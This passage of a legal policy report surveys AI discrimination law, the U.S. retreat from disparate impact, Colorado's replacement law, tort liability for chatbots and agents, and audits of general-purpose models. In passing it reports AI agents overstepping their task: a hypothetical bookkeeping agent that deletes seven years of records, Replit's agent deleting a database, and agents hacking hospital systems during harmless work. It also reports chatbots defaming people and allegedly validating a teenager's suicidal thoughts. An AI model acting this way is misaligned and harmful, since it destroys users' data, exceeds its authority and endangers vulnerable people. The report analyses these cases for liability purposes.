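Some scholars think that better access to evidence would not be enough. Edwin Eboigbe of the University of Illinois argues that people wrongly treat AI bias as one problem with one legal answer. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), he distinguishes three sources of bias, each with its own legal theory. They fit cases from earlier in this report:

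| Source of bias | Legal theory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that somebody wrote into the code | Disparate treatment | The St George's admissions program, which scored applicants by surname |
| A pattern learned from skewed data | Disparate impact | A hiring model that marks down a postcode |
| A design choice that nobody tested | A duty to investigate, still undeveloped | Health spending as the measure of health need |

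Eboigbe adds that an argument that works in one category may be useless or even self-defeating in another. A company might say, for instance, that nobody wrote the rule and the model learned it from past hiring. That helps against a charge of disparate treatment, but it comes close to admitting the first step of a disparate impact case.

The third row is the most likely gap, though it is smaller than it looks. Choosing health spending as the target is also a neutral practice that burdened Black patients, so where disparate impact law applies, it could cover that choice. But the law mostly doesn't require companies to look for the problem before anyone is hurt. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because a hospital gave them its records. Without researchers like them, a company can lawfully remain unaware of such a fault until somebody sues.

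Ralph Richard Banks of Stanford Law School and three co-authors argue more broadly that AI may reinforce inequality in ways that current doctrine is "poorly equipped to handle", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026). Their essay grew out of a closed conference of AI researchers, company representatives and civil rights lawyers in March 2026.

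Several kinds of bias found in experiments give that claim some support. Disparate treatment and disparate impact both require a decision about a person, so nobody can sue under either doctrine over the thousands of stories in which Maria is the struggling student. Prejudice against African American English fits neither doctrine well. It looks like disparate treatment, since the model responds to a cue closely linked to race, but nobody intended it, and a court might find intent only if an employer knew about the bias and kept using the model. Disparate impact is the safer route, but the claimant would have to compare applicants by dialect, which no employer records. The preference for model-written text may harm people in every group equally, in which case it is unfair but not legally discrimination.

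Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about British law, which has its own version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's report, accepts that many existing laws may apply to AI but calls the overall picture "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. Its examples include prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities. The committee also found that AI developers are too free to pass liability to the organizations that use their products, even though those organizations are often smaller and worse placed to find faults. It wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

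The committee's complaints are mainly about who is responsible for a harm and whether victims can find out about it and get redress. Resolving them would rarely require a new definition of discrimination. At St George's, an existing law was enough because an insider reported the program and one body was clearly responsible for acting on the report.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The American agencies' position of April 2024 lasted about nine months. In January 2025, after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI from its website. On April 23 Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to end disparate impact liability as far as possible, and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, the doctrine all but forces employers to consider race in order to avoid lawsuits. This worry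 has some basis, as the New Haven exam shows, though an employer can also avoid a lawsuit by choosing a test that better measures the ability to do the job. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact.

A president cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still applies to hiring, and the retreat is a decision not to enforce it. Workers whose charges the EEOC closed could still sue on their own, and Mobley's case continued. The EEOC had filed a brief in 2024 supporting his argument that the law covers Workday, and Lin continued to rule for him on the main disputes after the agency's policy changed.

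That decision matters most for applicants who cannot enforce the law themselves, including groups that rarely know they have a claim. The EEOC can open an investigation without waiting for a victim to complain and can demand a company's records, while an individual who suspects a model of discriminating has to sue first and then fight for access to them, as the claimants did before Beeler.

In other areas, the retreat has changed the law itself. The Civil Rights Act also bans race discrimination in programs that receive federal money, but in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue under that part of the Act over disparate impact alone. Only the agencies that provide the money could pursue such cases, using their own regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations. Suppose a police department uses its grants from the Justice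 Department to run a crime-prediction program that unintentionally sends officers mostly to Black neighborhoods. Under that part of the Act, residents can't sue over the disparity, and the Justice Department no longer has a rule to enforce. This is a real gap, because even perfect evidence would not help the residents. Lending law may be moving the same way, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to drop disparate impact from its credit rules.

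### Colorado's replacement law

States can make up for some of this. In 2024 Colorado passed an act that would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which is close to the duty to investigate that Eboigbe finds undeveloped. The state repealed and replaced the act on May 14, 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and deals mostly with information. It covers tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance, health care and public services, but exempts many insurers and health providers.

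A company has to tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it and how to request more information, including the tool's name and developer. The person can correct false data and ask a human with authority to reconsider, but only as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The law does not require anyone to correct a score or a prediction.

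An applicant in Colorado will therefore no longer have to guess from the time of an email whether software was involved in the decision. The law creates no new right to sue, but it confirms that both developers and users of these tools can be liable under the state's existing discrimination law, in proportion to their fault. It also voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other, which addresses the problem the British committee described. A developer is not liable if a customer uses its model in a way it neither intended nor advertised, so an employer that quietly ranks applicants with a general chatbot may be solely liable for the results. The notice an applicant receives covers only the decision about her, so it doesn't include the figures for other applicants that she would need to prove disparate impact.

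California's rules start on the same day as Colorado's law but cover fewer systems. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's law also covers tools that guide or assist it. If Workday is right that its customers stay in control, its software could fall outside California's rules but still be covered by Colorado's.

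Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's department to carry out the law in its first fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least a year's delay. Consumer groups including EPIC want stricter rules.

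xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier act, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended as a result. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on November 20, still gives January 1 as the deadline. A policy of pursuing only intentional violations would be an odd fit for biased models in any case, since their makers seldom intend the bias.

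## Whether liability law covers chatbots and agents

If a chatbot misinforms someone or an AI agent deletes their files, they usually have no discrimination claim and mostly depend on tort law for compensation. Tort law lets people sue for losses that others cause them, and judges developed most of its rules before software existed. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules are adequate for chatbots and agents, and courts have decided very few such cases.

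### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is the general rule. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused her damage. The defendant's state of mind hardly matters. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites an English case from 1837 about a man who ignored repeated warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard. The court judged him by the caution a person of ordinary prudence would have shown rather than by his own opinion of the risk.

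Product liability is a stricter set of rules for companies that make and sell goods. The table gives the usual American rules for these claims and for defamation, though states differ.

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation and damage | None, because the court looks at conduct |
| Manufacturing defect | The item differed from its intended design and caused injury | None |
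| Design defect | A reasonable, safer design would have avoided the injury | None, though the test resembles negligence |
| Failure to warn | The maker gave no adequate warning of a risk | The maker knew or should have known of the risk |
| Defamation of a private person | Someone published a false and damaging statement of fact | At least carelessness about the truth |
| Defamation of a public figure | The same | Knowledge that it was false, or reckless disregard for the truth |

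An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't owe a duty or pay damages. A liability claim over harm from a chatbot or agent has to be against a person or a company.

### An agent that deletes a client's records

Suppose a bookkeeping firm gives an AI agent access to a client's records and asks it to merge duplicate invoices. The agent also deletes seven years of other records, and the client spends $200,000 rebuilding them. The client sues both the firm and the agent's developer for negligence.

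The firm owes the client a duty because it agreed to look after the records. The developer has no contract with the client. Many American states don't allow a negligence claim between strangers over a purely financial loss, and courts haven't settled whether deleted data count as damaged property. The claim against the developer could therefore fail for lack of a duty.

Courts can use a test named after the judge Learned Hand to decide whether there was a breach. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that under this test a defendant is liable only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the expected harm. If the agent has a 1 in 500 chance each year of destroying records like these, the expected loss is $400 a year. The firm would then be negligent to go without a backup service that costs $100 a year, but not to decide against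 paying someone $30,000 a year to approve every command.

If 10,000 similar firms use the agent, their expected losses total $4 million a year. If the developer could prevent most of these losses by spending $500,000 on a confirmation step before every deletion, it is negligent not to do so. This is the economic reason Herbosch thinks developers should generally bear responsibility.

To prove causation, the client must also show that the records would have survived if the defendant had taken proper care. This is easy if the firm had no backup. It is harder if the client blames the developer for training the agent badly, because a well-trained agent might have made the same mistake. Suppose an expert reruns the task many times, and the agent deletes records in 10 of every 1,000 runs, while a properly trained version does so in 7. Better training would then prevent about 30 percent of these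 deletions. Courts normally require a probability above 50 percent that proper care would have prevented the loss, so the client would get nothing from the developer. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which the client would get 30 percent of its loss, or $60,000.

Damage is the simplest element here, since the client has a $200,000 bill. If the client could have restored the records, as Jason Lemkin did after Replit's agent deleted his database, it would have little to claim.

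But if everyone took reasonable care and the records were lost anyway, nobody was negligent and the client bears the loss. Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Tort law has always left some victims without compensation, such as a pedestrian hit by a careful driver who has an unexpected heart attack. How many people harmed by agents go uncompensated depends on how often agents fail despite reasonable precautions.

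### The law of the horse

In 1996 the federal judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Many court cases concern horse sales, horse races or people kicked by horses, but he argued that a student would learn more from courses on contracts, property and torts than from a course that collected all the horse cases. He was arguing against what lawyers now call technological exceptionalism, the belief that a new technology is so different that it needs its own legal framework.

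Dickinson applies the same argument to AI, using the elevator as an example. Judges handled early elevator accidents under the ordinary reasonable-care rule. Legislatures then added special laws, some of them odd. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson argues that such laws soon become outdated and that large companies tend to shape them in their favor. He also sees no need for a new rule on defamation by chatbot, because existing law requires publication and fault whether or not a person wrote the words, and a company can be at fault for designing its model carelessly.

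One of the cases in Dickinson's footnotes suggests that general law can be slow to adapt. In 1895 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the claimant had no contract with the company. American courts began to abandon that requirement in earnest only in 1916, and strict liability for defective products followed in the 1960s. In the meantime, many injured people had no claim against manufacturers.

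The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, also concluded that AI needs no new liability regime for now. According to *Old Law, New Tech*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld, the taskforce expects liability to depend mainly on who controlled the risk. Courts would ask the usual questions about duty, breach and causation. A professional could be liable for accepting an AI system's output without adequate review, and perhaps one day for failing to use AI. Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, so someone injured by a faulty toaster doesn't have to prove carelessness. But this strict liability probably doesn't cover software-only services or general-purpose models, so someone harmed by a chatbot would usually have to prove carelessness.

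Herbosch also thinks existing law is mostly adequate, but wants one substantial change. Courts usually treat flaws that come from training as design defects, so the claimant has to show that a reasonable developer could have done better. Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable even without fault. He adds that more fundamental reform may be needed if AI continues to advance rapidly.

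The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, points out that courts needed no AI law to punish lawyers for citing invented cases. It also quotes Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said in 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Cato accepts that some existing rules may fit AI badly, but it mainly worries that those rules will be too strict.

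### Opacity, intent and speech

Critics of this view often start with the opacity of models. A claimant may be unable to find out why a model gave a particular answer, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Herbosch largely agrees, and warns that victims will bear these losses themselves without some legal help. Opacity makes these harms newly difficult to prove, but it doesn't mean that the law lacks a rule for them.

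The law may have a real gap where it requires intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main American law against hacking requires it. A person who tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers has that intent, but if the agent breaks in while doing a harmless task, perhaps nobody does. The article also reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. His warning is convincing for criminal law, but the gap is smaller in civil cases, because the hospital could still sue for negligence if somebody had been careless.

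Another dispute is whether a chatbot is a product or speech. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify edible mushrooms. It held that product liability didn't apply, because the ideas in a book aren't a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photograph resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts. If its answers count as the company's own speech, the company may also have a First Amendment defense.

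Several companies may share responsibility. One develops a model, another builds an agent with it, a third sells the agent to a business, and the business writes the instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents exist for dividing responsibility among them. But cars and medicines also have long supply chains, and courts have ways of dividing damages among the companies involved. The user's role is a harder problem, because the wording of a request can change what a model does, whereas a driver's instructions don't change how a car's brakes work.

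Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that, for the most advanced models, liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and wants the government or neutral experts to check developers' precautions in advance. One reason to agree is that a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, nine-tenths of the loss falls on other people. This problem matters much more for catastrophes than for small losses such as deleted invoices.

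### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), take a position between these views. They agree with Dickinson that conventional tort law, with minor adjustments, can handle many of the difficulties. They argue that opacity matters less than people think, because a court can judge whether a company acted reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

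Abraham and Sharkey don't think a single rule will work for all of AI. Treating every system as a product, treating every system as a service, or giving all developers immunity would usually be unworkable. Such immunity would resemble Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. They would instead use negligence for some applications and harms, and product liability, strict liability or special legislation for others. This is sensible, since a self-driving car and a chatbot companion have little in common legally. But judges would have many choices to make, and until they make them, a company that sells one model for fifty purposes can't be sure which rules apply.

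### A bereavement fare and a false accusation

Existing liability law easily covered a chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the idea, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had cost him money when he relied on it. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including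 interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also unusually simple, because the same company published the answer and sold the ticket. German courts have reached similar decisions. Hausfeld reports that the higher regional court in Hamm held a company responsible for false statements by its website's chatbot. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the information themselves.

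In Walters v. OpenAI, by contrast, the company won. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court rejected his claim without a trial, for three main reasons. The court found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the story as fact, because ChatGPT had warned about errors and he soon established that the story was false. It also found that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was negligent, and that as a public figure he had to show more than negligence. Finally, it found that he had suffered no loss.

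The accountant in this report's opening example, whom a chatbot falsely called an embezzler, would have a better case than Walters because he is a private person and lost a client who believed the story. He would still have to show that the chatbot's maker had been careless, and a company that makes serious efforts to reduce errors may not have been careless. Warnings like ChatGPT's would also count against him in Georgia, though probably less in the German court that ruled against Google.

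### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the company's chatbots, which imitate fictional characters, and that their design made them dangerous for children. The company argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. Judge Conway declined at that stage to treat the output as speech. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not over the ideas the app expressed.

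This distinction helps with the mushroom problem because a claimant can challenge how a company built a chatbot without asking the court to treat each sentence it produces as a product defect. The distinction may be hard to apply to sycophancy, a design feature that users experience entirely as words. Conway also kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the chatbots. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

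In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI released the model without adequate safety testing. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that Adam had shown signs of risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. By the end of 2025 no court had ruled on the claims.

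The Raines will probably find causation the hardest element to prove, for the same reasons that it is hard to show that chatbot use harms mental health in general. American courts have also traditionally, with some exceptions, treated suicide as a free act that breaks the chain of causation. The design claims look easier to fit into existing law, because OpenAI could control how ChatGPT responded to a user in distress.

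Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. They allege that negligence led to a 15-year-old's death and to other people's mental health problems. Another suit from that month would test whether a chatbot has to meet a professional's standards. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents accuse ChatGPT of effectively practicing medicine without a license, because it allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

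### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has legislated on some of the questions that American judges are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces one from 1985. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Under the directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product, except for free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. Someone injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that anyone was careless, and medically recognized psychological harm counts as injury.

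The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim about an opaque system. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant can instead show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court can then presume that it exists, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

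But the directive wouldn't help the bookkeeping firm's client. It compensates individuals, not companies, and covers lost data only if nobody used them for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover financial loss or reputational damage by itself, so the claim would need another legal basis.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made such negligence claims easier. If a claimant showed fault and harm, a court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that fall outside the product rules therefore still depend on each country's law.

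### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration also prefers liability to new safety rules. Eastland writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would be more effective. On October 9, 2026, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm, but didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so.

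Some members of Congress think the law needs to change first. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a bill about hacking by agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make the companies that develop and operate agents civilly and criminally liable. Stanciuc says the test for developers is whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A prosecutor could then base a case on a company's carelessness when no person intended the attack, which would fill the gap Weil described.

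Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, goes further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. This bill would do much to settle whether a chatbot is a product, though courts could still find that the First Amendment protects some of its output.

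The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that limits strict liability to catastrophic harm. The bill would bar a company from arguing in its defense that its AI model "acted on its own". A companion draft would treat the developer as the manufacturer and void contracts that shift its liability to other businesses.

All of these were still proposals in November 2026. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress and were preparing more AI bills, including on liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Herbosch warns that imposing liability too readily could discourage companies from releasing imperfect tools that would benefit society later. Trahan's draft has the better answer for the client whose records disappeared even though everyone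 was careful, because the developer chose to sell the agent and can spread the cost across all its customers. It would help the Raines less, because even under strict liability a claimant normally has to prove that the product caused the harm.

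## Whether rules and audits built for scoring systems fit general-purpose models

Lawsuits can only follow an injury, but regulators also try to prevent injuries. Over the past decade they have mostly done so by making companies test their systems, publish the results and tell people when software is being used to evaluate them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods assume a system with one task. Three of the paper's four authors helped to develop the older approach, which gives their criticism some weight. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst wrote an influential 2016 article on data mining and disparate impact law, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian worked on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

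Lawmakers often mix up scoring systems and general-purpose models. A 2025 New Mexico bill covers AI that generates content, but would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender could list income and postcode, but no such list exists for a chatbot's output. Conversely, a New York bill defines AI as software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, but adds rules against the theft of model weights, which mainly concern large generative models.

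### Rules for a model with no fixed purpose

Hiring scores, credit scores and tenant screening raise much the same concerns about whether a score is fair to someone's group, why they got it and how they can challenge it. A single law can therefore cover all three, as Colorado's 2024 act tried to do. A general-purpose model can rank tenants too, but it also writes bedtime stories, which may be unsuitable for children, drafts legal documents, which may cite invented cases, and writes code, which may have security holes. A rule for the model itself has to rest on something all these uses share. Wang and colleagues think they share little except technical facts about the model, such as its size and the amount of computing used to train it.

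Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a flawed proxy for danger, just as health spending was a flawed proxy for need. A threshold based on computing power can miss a small model used to run a disinformation campaign and catch a large one used to forecast the climate. Companies can also design their models to avoid the threshold, as seed producers did with European rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules covered plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, so producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead, and the resulting crops may be no safer.

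Wang and colleagues call rules for general-purpose models "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and would generally regulate what people use AI for and what happens as a result. An employer that used a chatbot to reject applicants would then face the same rule as one that used a scoring model.

### The same audit on two systems

According to Wang and colleagues, policymakers have come to expect audits to be targeted, well scoped and reproducible. A targeted audit measures how well the system does its job. A well-scoped audit covers the situations in which people will use the system. An audit is reproducible if another auditor would get the same result.

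Suppose a scoring model predicts which applicants a company's recruiters would invite to an interview. An auditor runs it on the records of 1,400 past applicants that the developer kept out of the training data, compares its predictions with the recruiters' decisions, and then compares the pass rates for men and women. The model passes 240 of 800 men (30 percent) and 150 of 600 women (25 percent). The women's rate is 83 percent of the men's, just above the 80 percent threshold that American guidelines use as a warning sign. The audit has a clear target because the model makes only one kind of prediction, and its scope is manageable because the model accepts only a dozen fields from the application form. A second auditor with the same records would get the same counts.

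Even a good audit of this kind doesn't check whether the system was given the right task. The hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs would have done well on a test of how accurately it predicted spending.

Now suppose the employer gives the same 1,400 applications to a chatbot and asks whom to interview.

*The developer has no specific target when it tests the model.* Nobody trained the chatbot for hiring. Before release, the developer can test general qualities such as reasoning or bias, often with multiple-choice questions, but the results may predict little about how the chatbot behaves in hiring. For example, a developer that tested Törnberg's 19 models only by swapping names would have missed their heavy bias against African American English.

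*Scope is the most serious failure.* The employer can change the instructions, the job advertisement, the format of the résumés, the documents attached, and whether the model sees applicants one at a time or side by side. With only four versions of each, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and testing them all on 1,400 applications would take more than 1.4 million runs. The tests would still miss any wording the auditor hadn't thought of, and Karvonen and Marks's results show how much a few added details can matter.

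*Reproducibility fails only in part.* Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness. If a hiring chatbot repeated 97 percent of its decisions, as GPT-4o-mini did in Priest's test, a second run would change about 24 decisions on men and 18 on women. Most of the changes would cancel out, but a ratio of 83 percent could easily come out as 80 or 86. An auditor can reduce this variation by averaging several runs. A harder problem arises when a developer changes the model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, because the audit no longer describes the current product.

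An employer can make a general-purpose model much easier to audit by keeping the model version, the instructions and the format of the applications the same. The audit then has a specific task, a limited range of inputs and nearly repeatable results. Audits therefore fail mainly when they test the model outside the setting in which people will use it, a mistake that Wang and colleagues call the "framing trap". This is a good argument for regulating uses, since only the employer knows the whole setup. But regulating uses also means that thousands of employers have to pay for tests, and most of them know much less about the model than its developer does.

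### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make employers responsible through Local Law 144. They may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. An independent auditor must compare results by sex, race and combinations of the two, but the law sets no threshold that a tool must meet.

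In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers as a job seeker would and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The others had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this test, so two companies can use the same model and only one of them may need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell an employer without such software from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

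Nearly all the published audits gave ratios above 80 percent. Employers may have chosen fair tools, or those with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, because anyone who wants to sue could use them as evidence. A discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for a year of violations, which is at most $547,500 in theory.

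The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. The city had received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain about it.

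Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

These failures happened with conventional hiring tools, which should be the easy case. They show what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, but provide little evidence about whether audits can find bias. Chatbots make the law's weaknesses worse. An employer that asks a chatbot for a written summary of each applicant, with no score or ranking, could argue that it isn't using a covered tool. The city also lets employers share an audit based on their pooled records. This makes sense if they all use a tool in the same way, but if each gives a chatbot different instructions, the pooled figure averages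 the results of what are in effect different tools.

### New kinds of expertise and a longer supply chain

Critics of scoring models mostly worried about discrimination, privacy and due process. The debate over general-purpose models also involves writers whose books went into the training data, people whom chatbots have defamed, and specialists in biological weapons. Copyright lawyers argue about fair use after somebody has copied a work, while weapons specialists restrict dangerous materials in advance because waiting for evidence is too dangerous. Wang and colleagues fear that a single AI law would fit both fields badly and leave out the people who know most about each.

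Responsibility is also harder to trace. The developer of a credit score and the lender that buys it both know what it is for. With a general-purpose model, one company may train it, another adapt it, a third build it into an application and a fourth use the application to hire people. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites work by Cobbe and colleagues on the "accountability horizon", meaning that companies see little of the chain beyond the firms they contract with. An employer may not know whose model its hiring software contains, and the developer may not know its model is used for hiring.

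Under product liability law, a company that makes a part, such as the brakes for a car, is generally liable only if the part was defective or the company was substantially involved in fitting it to the finished product. This works because a court can consider the brakes separately from the car. But when a customer fine-tunes a model, the model changes, and no separate part remains to examine. In Betley's hostile version of GPT-4o, the fault lay partly in how the original model generalized and partly in the insecure code that the researchers fine-tuned it on, and a court would have trouble separating the two.

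Wang and colleagues don't conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since there are only a few large developers, they control the core of the system, and everyone further down the chain depends on them.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

The European Union's *AI Act* has separate rules for uses and for models. Its high-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring. General-purpose models have their own chapter, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". California also has rules for some uses, including automated hiring, but its 2025 law, SB 53, covers only models.

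| | EU, high-risk uses | EU, systemic-risk models | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | A use such as hiring or lending | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Control risks, check data for bias, allow human oversight | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents |
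| Start date | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later | January 1, 2026 |

The rules closest to what Wang and colleagues recommend are therefore the last to apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponing them took effect six days earlier. Companies were supposed to rely on detailed technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. The delay also shows a drawback of regulating uses, since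 somebody has to work out what good practice means for each one.

The amendment does help auditors. To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, an auditor needs data on people's ethnicity, but European data protection law tightly restricts its use. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this exception to organizations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A chatbot developer can now use the data under those conditions.

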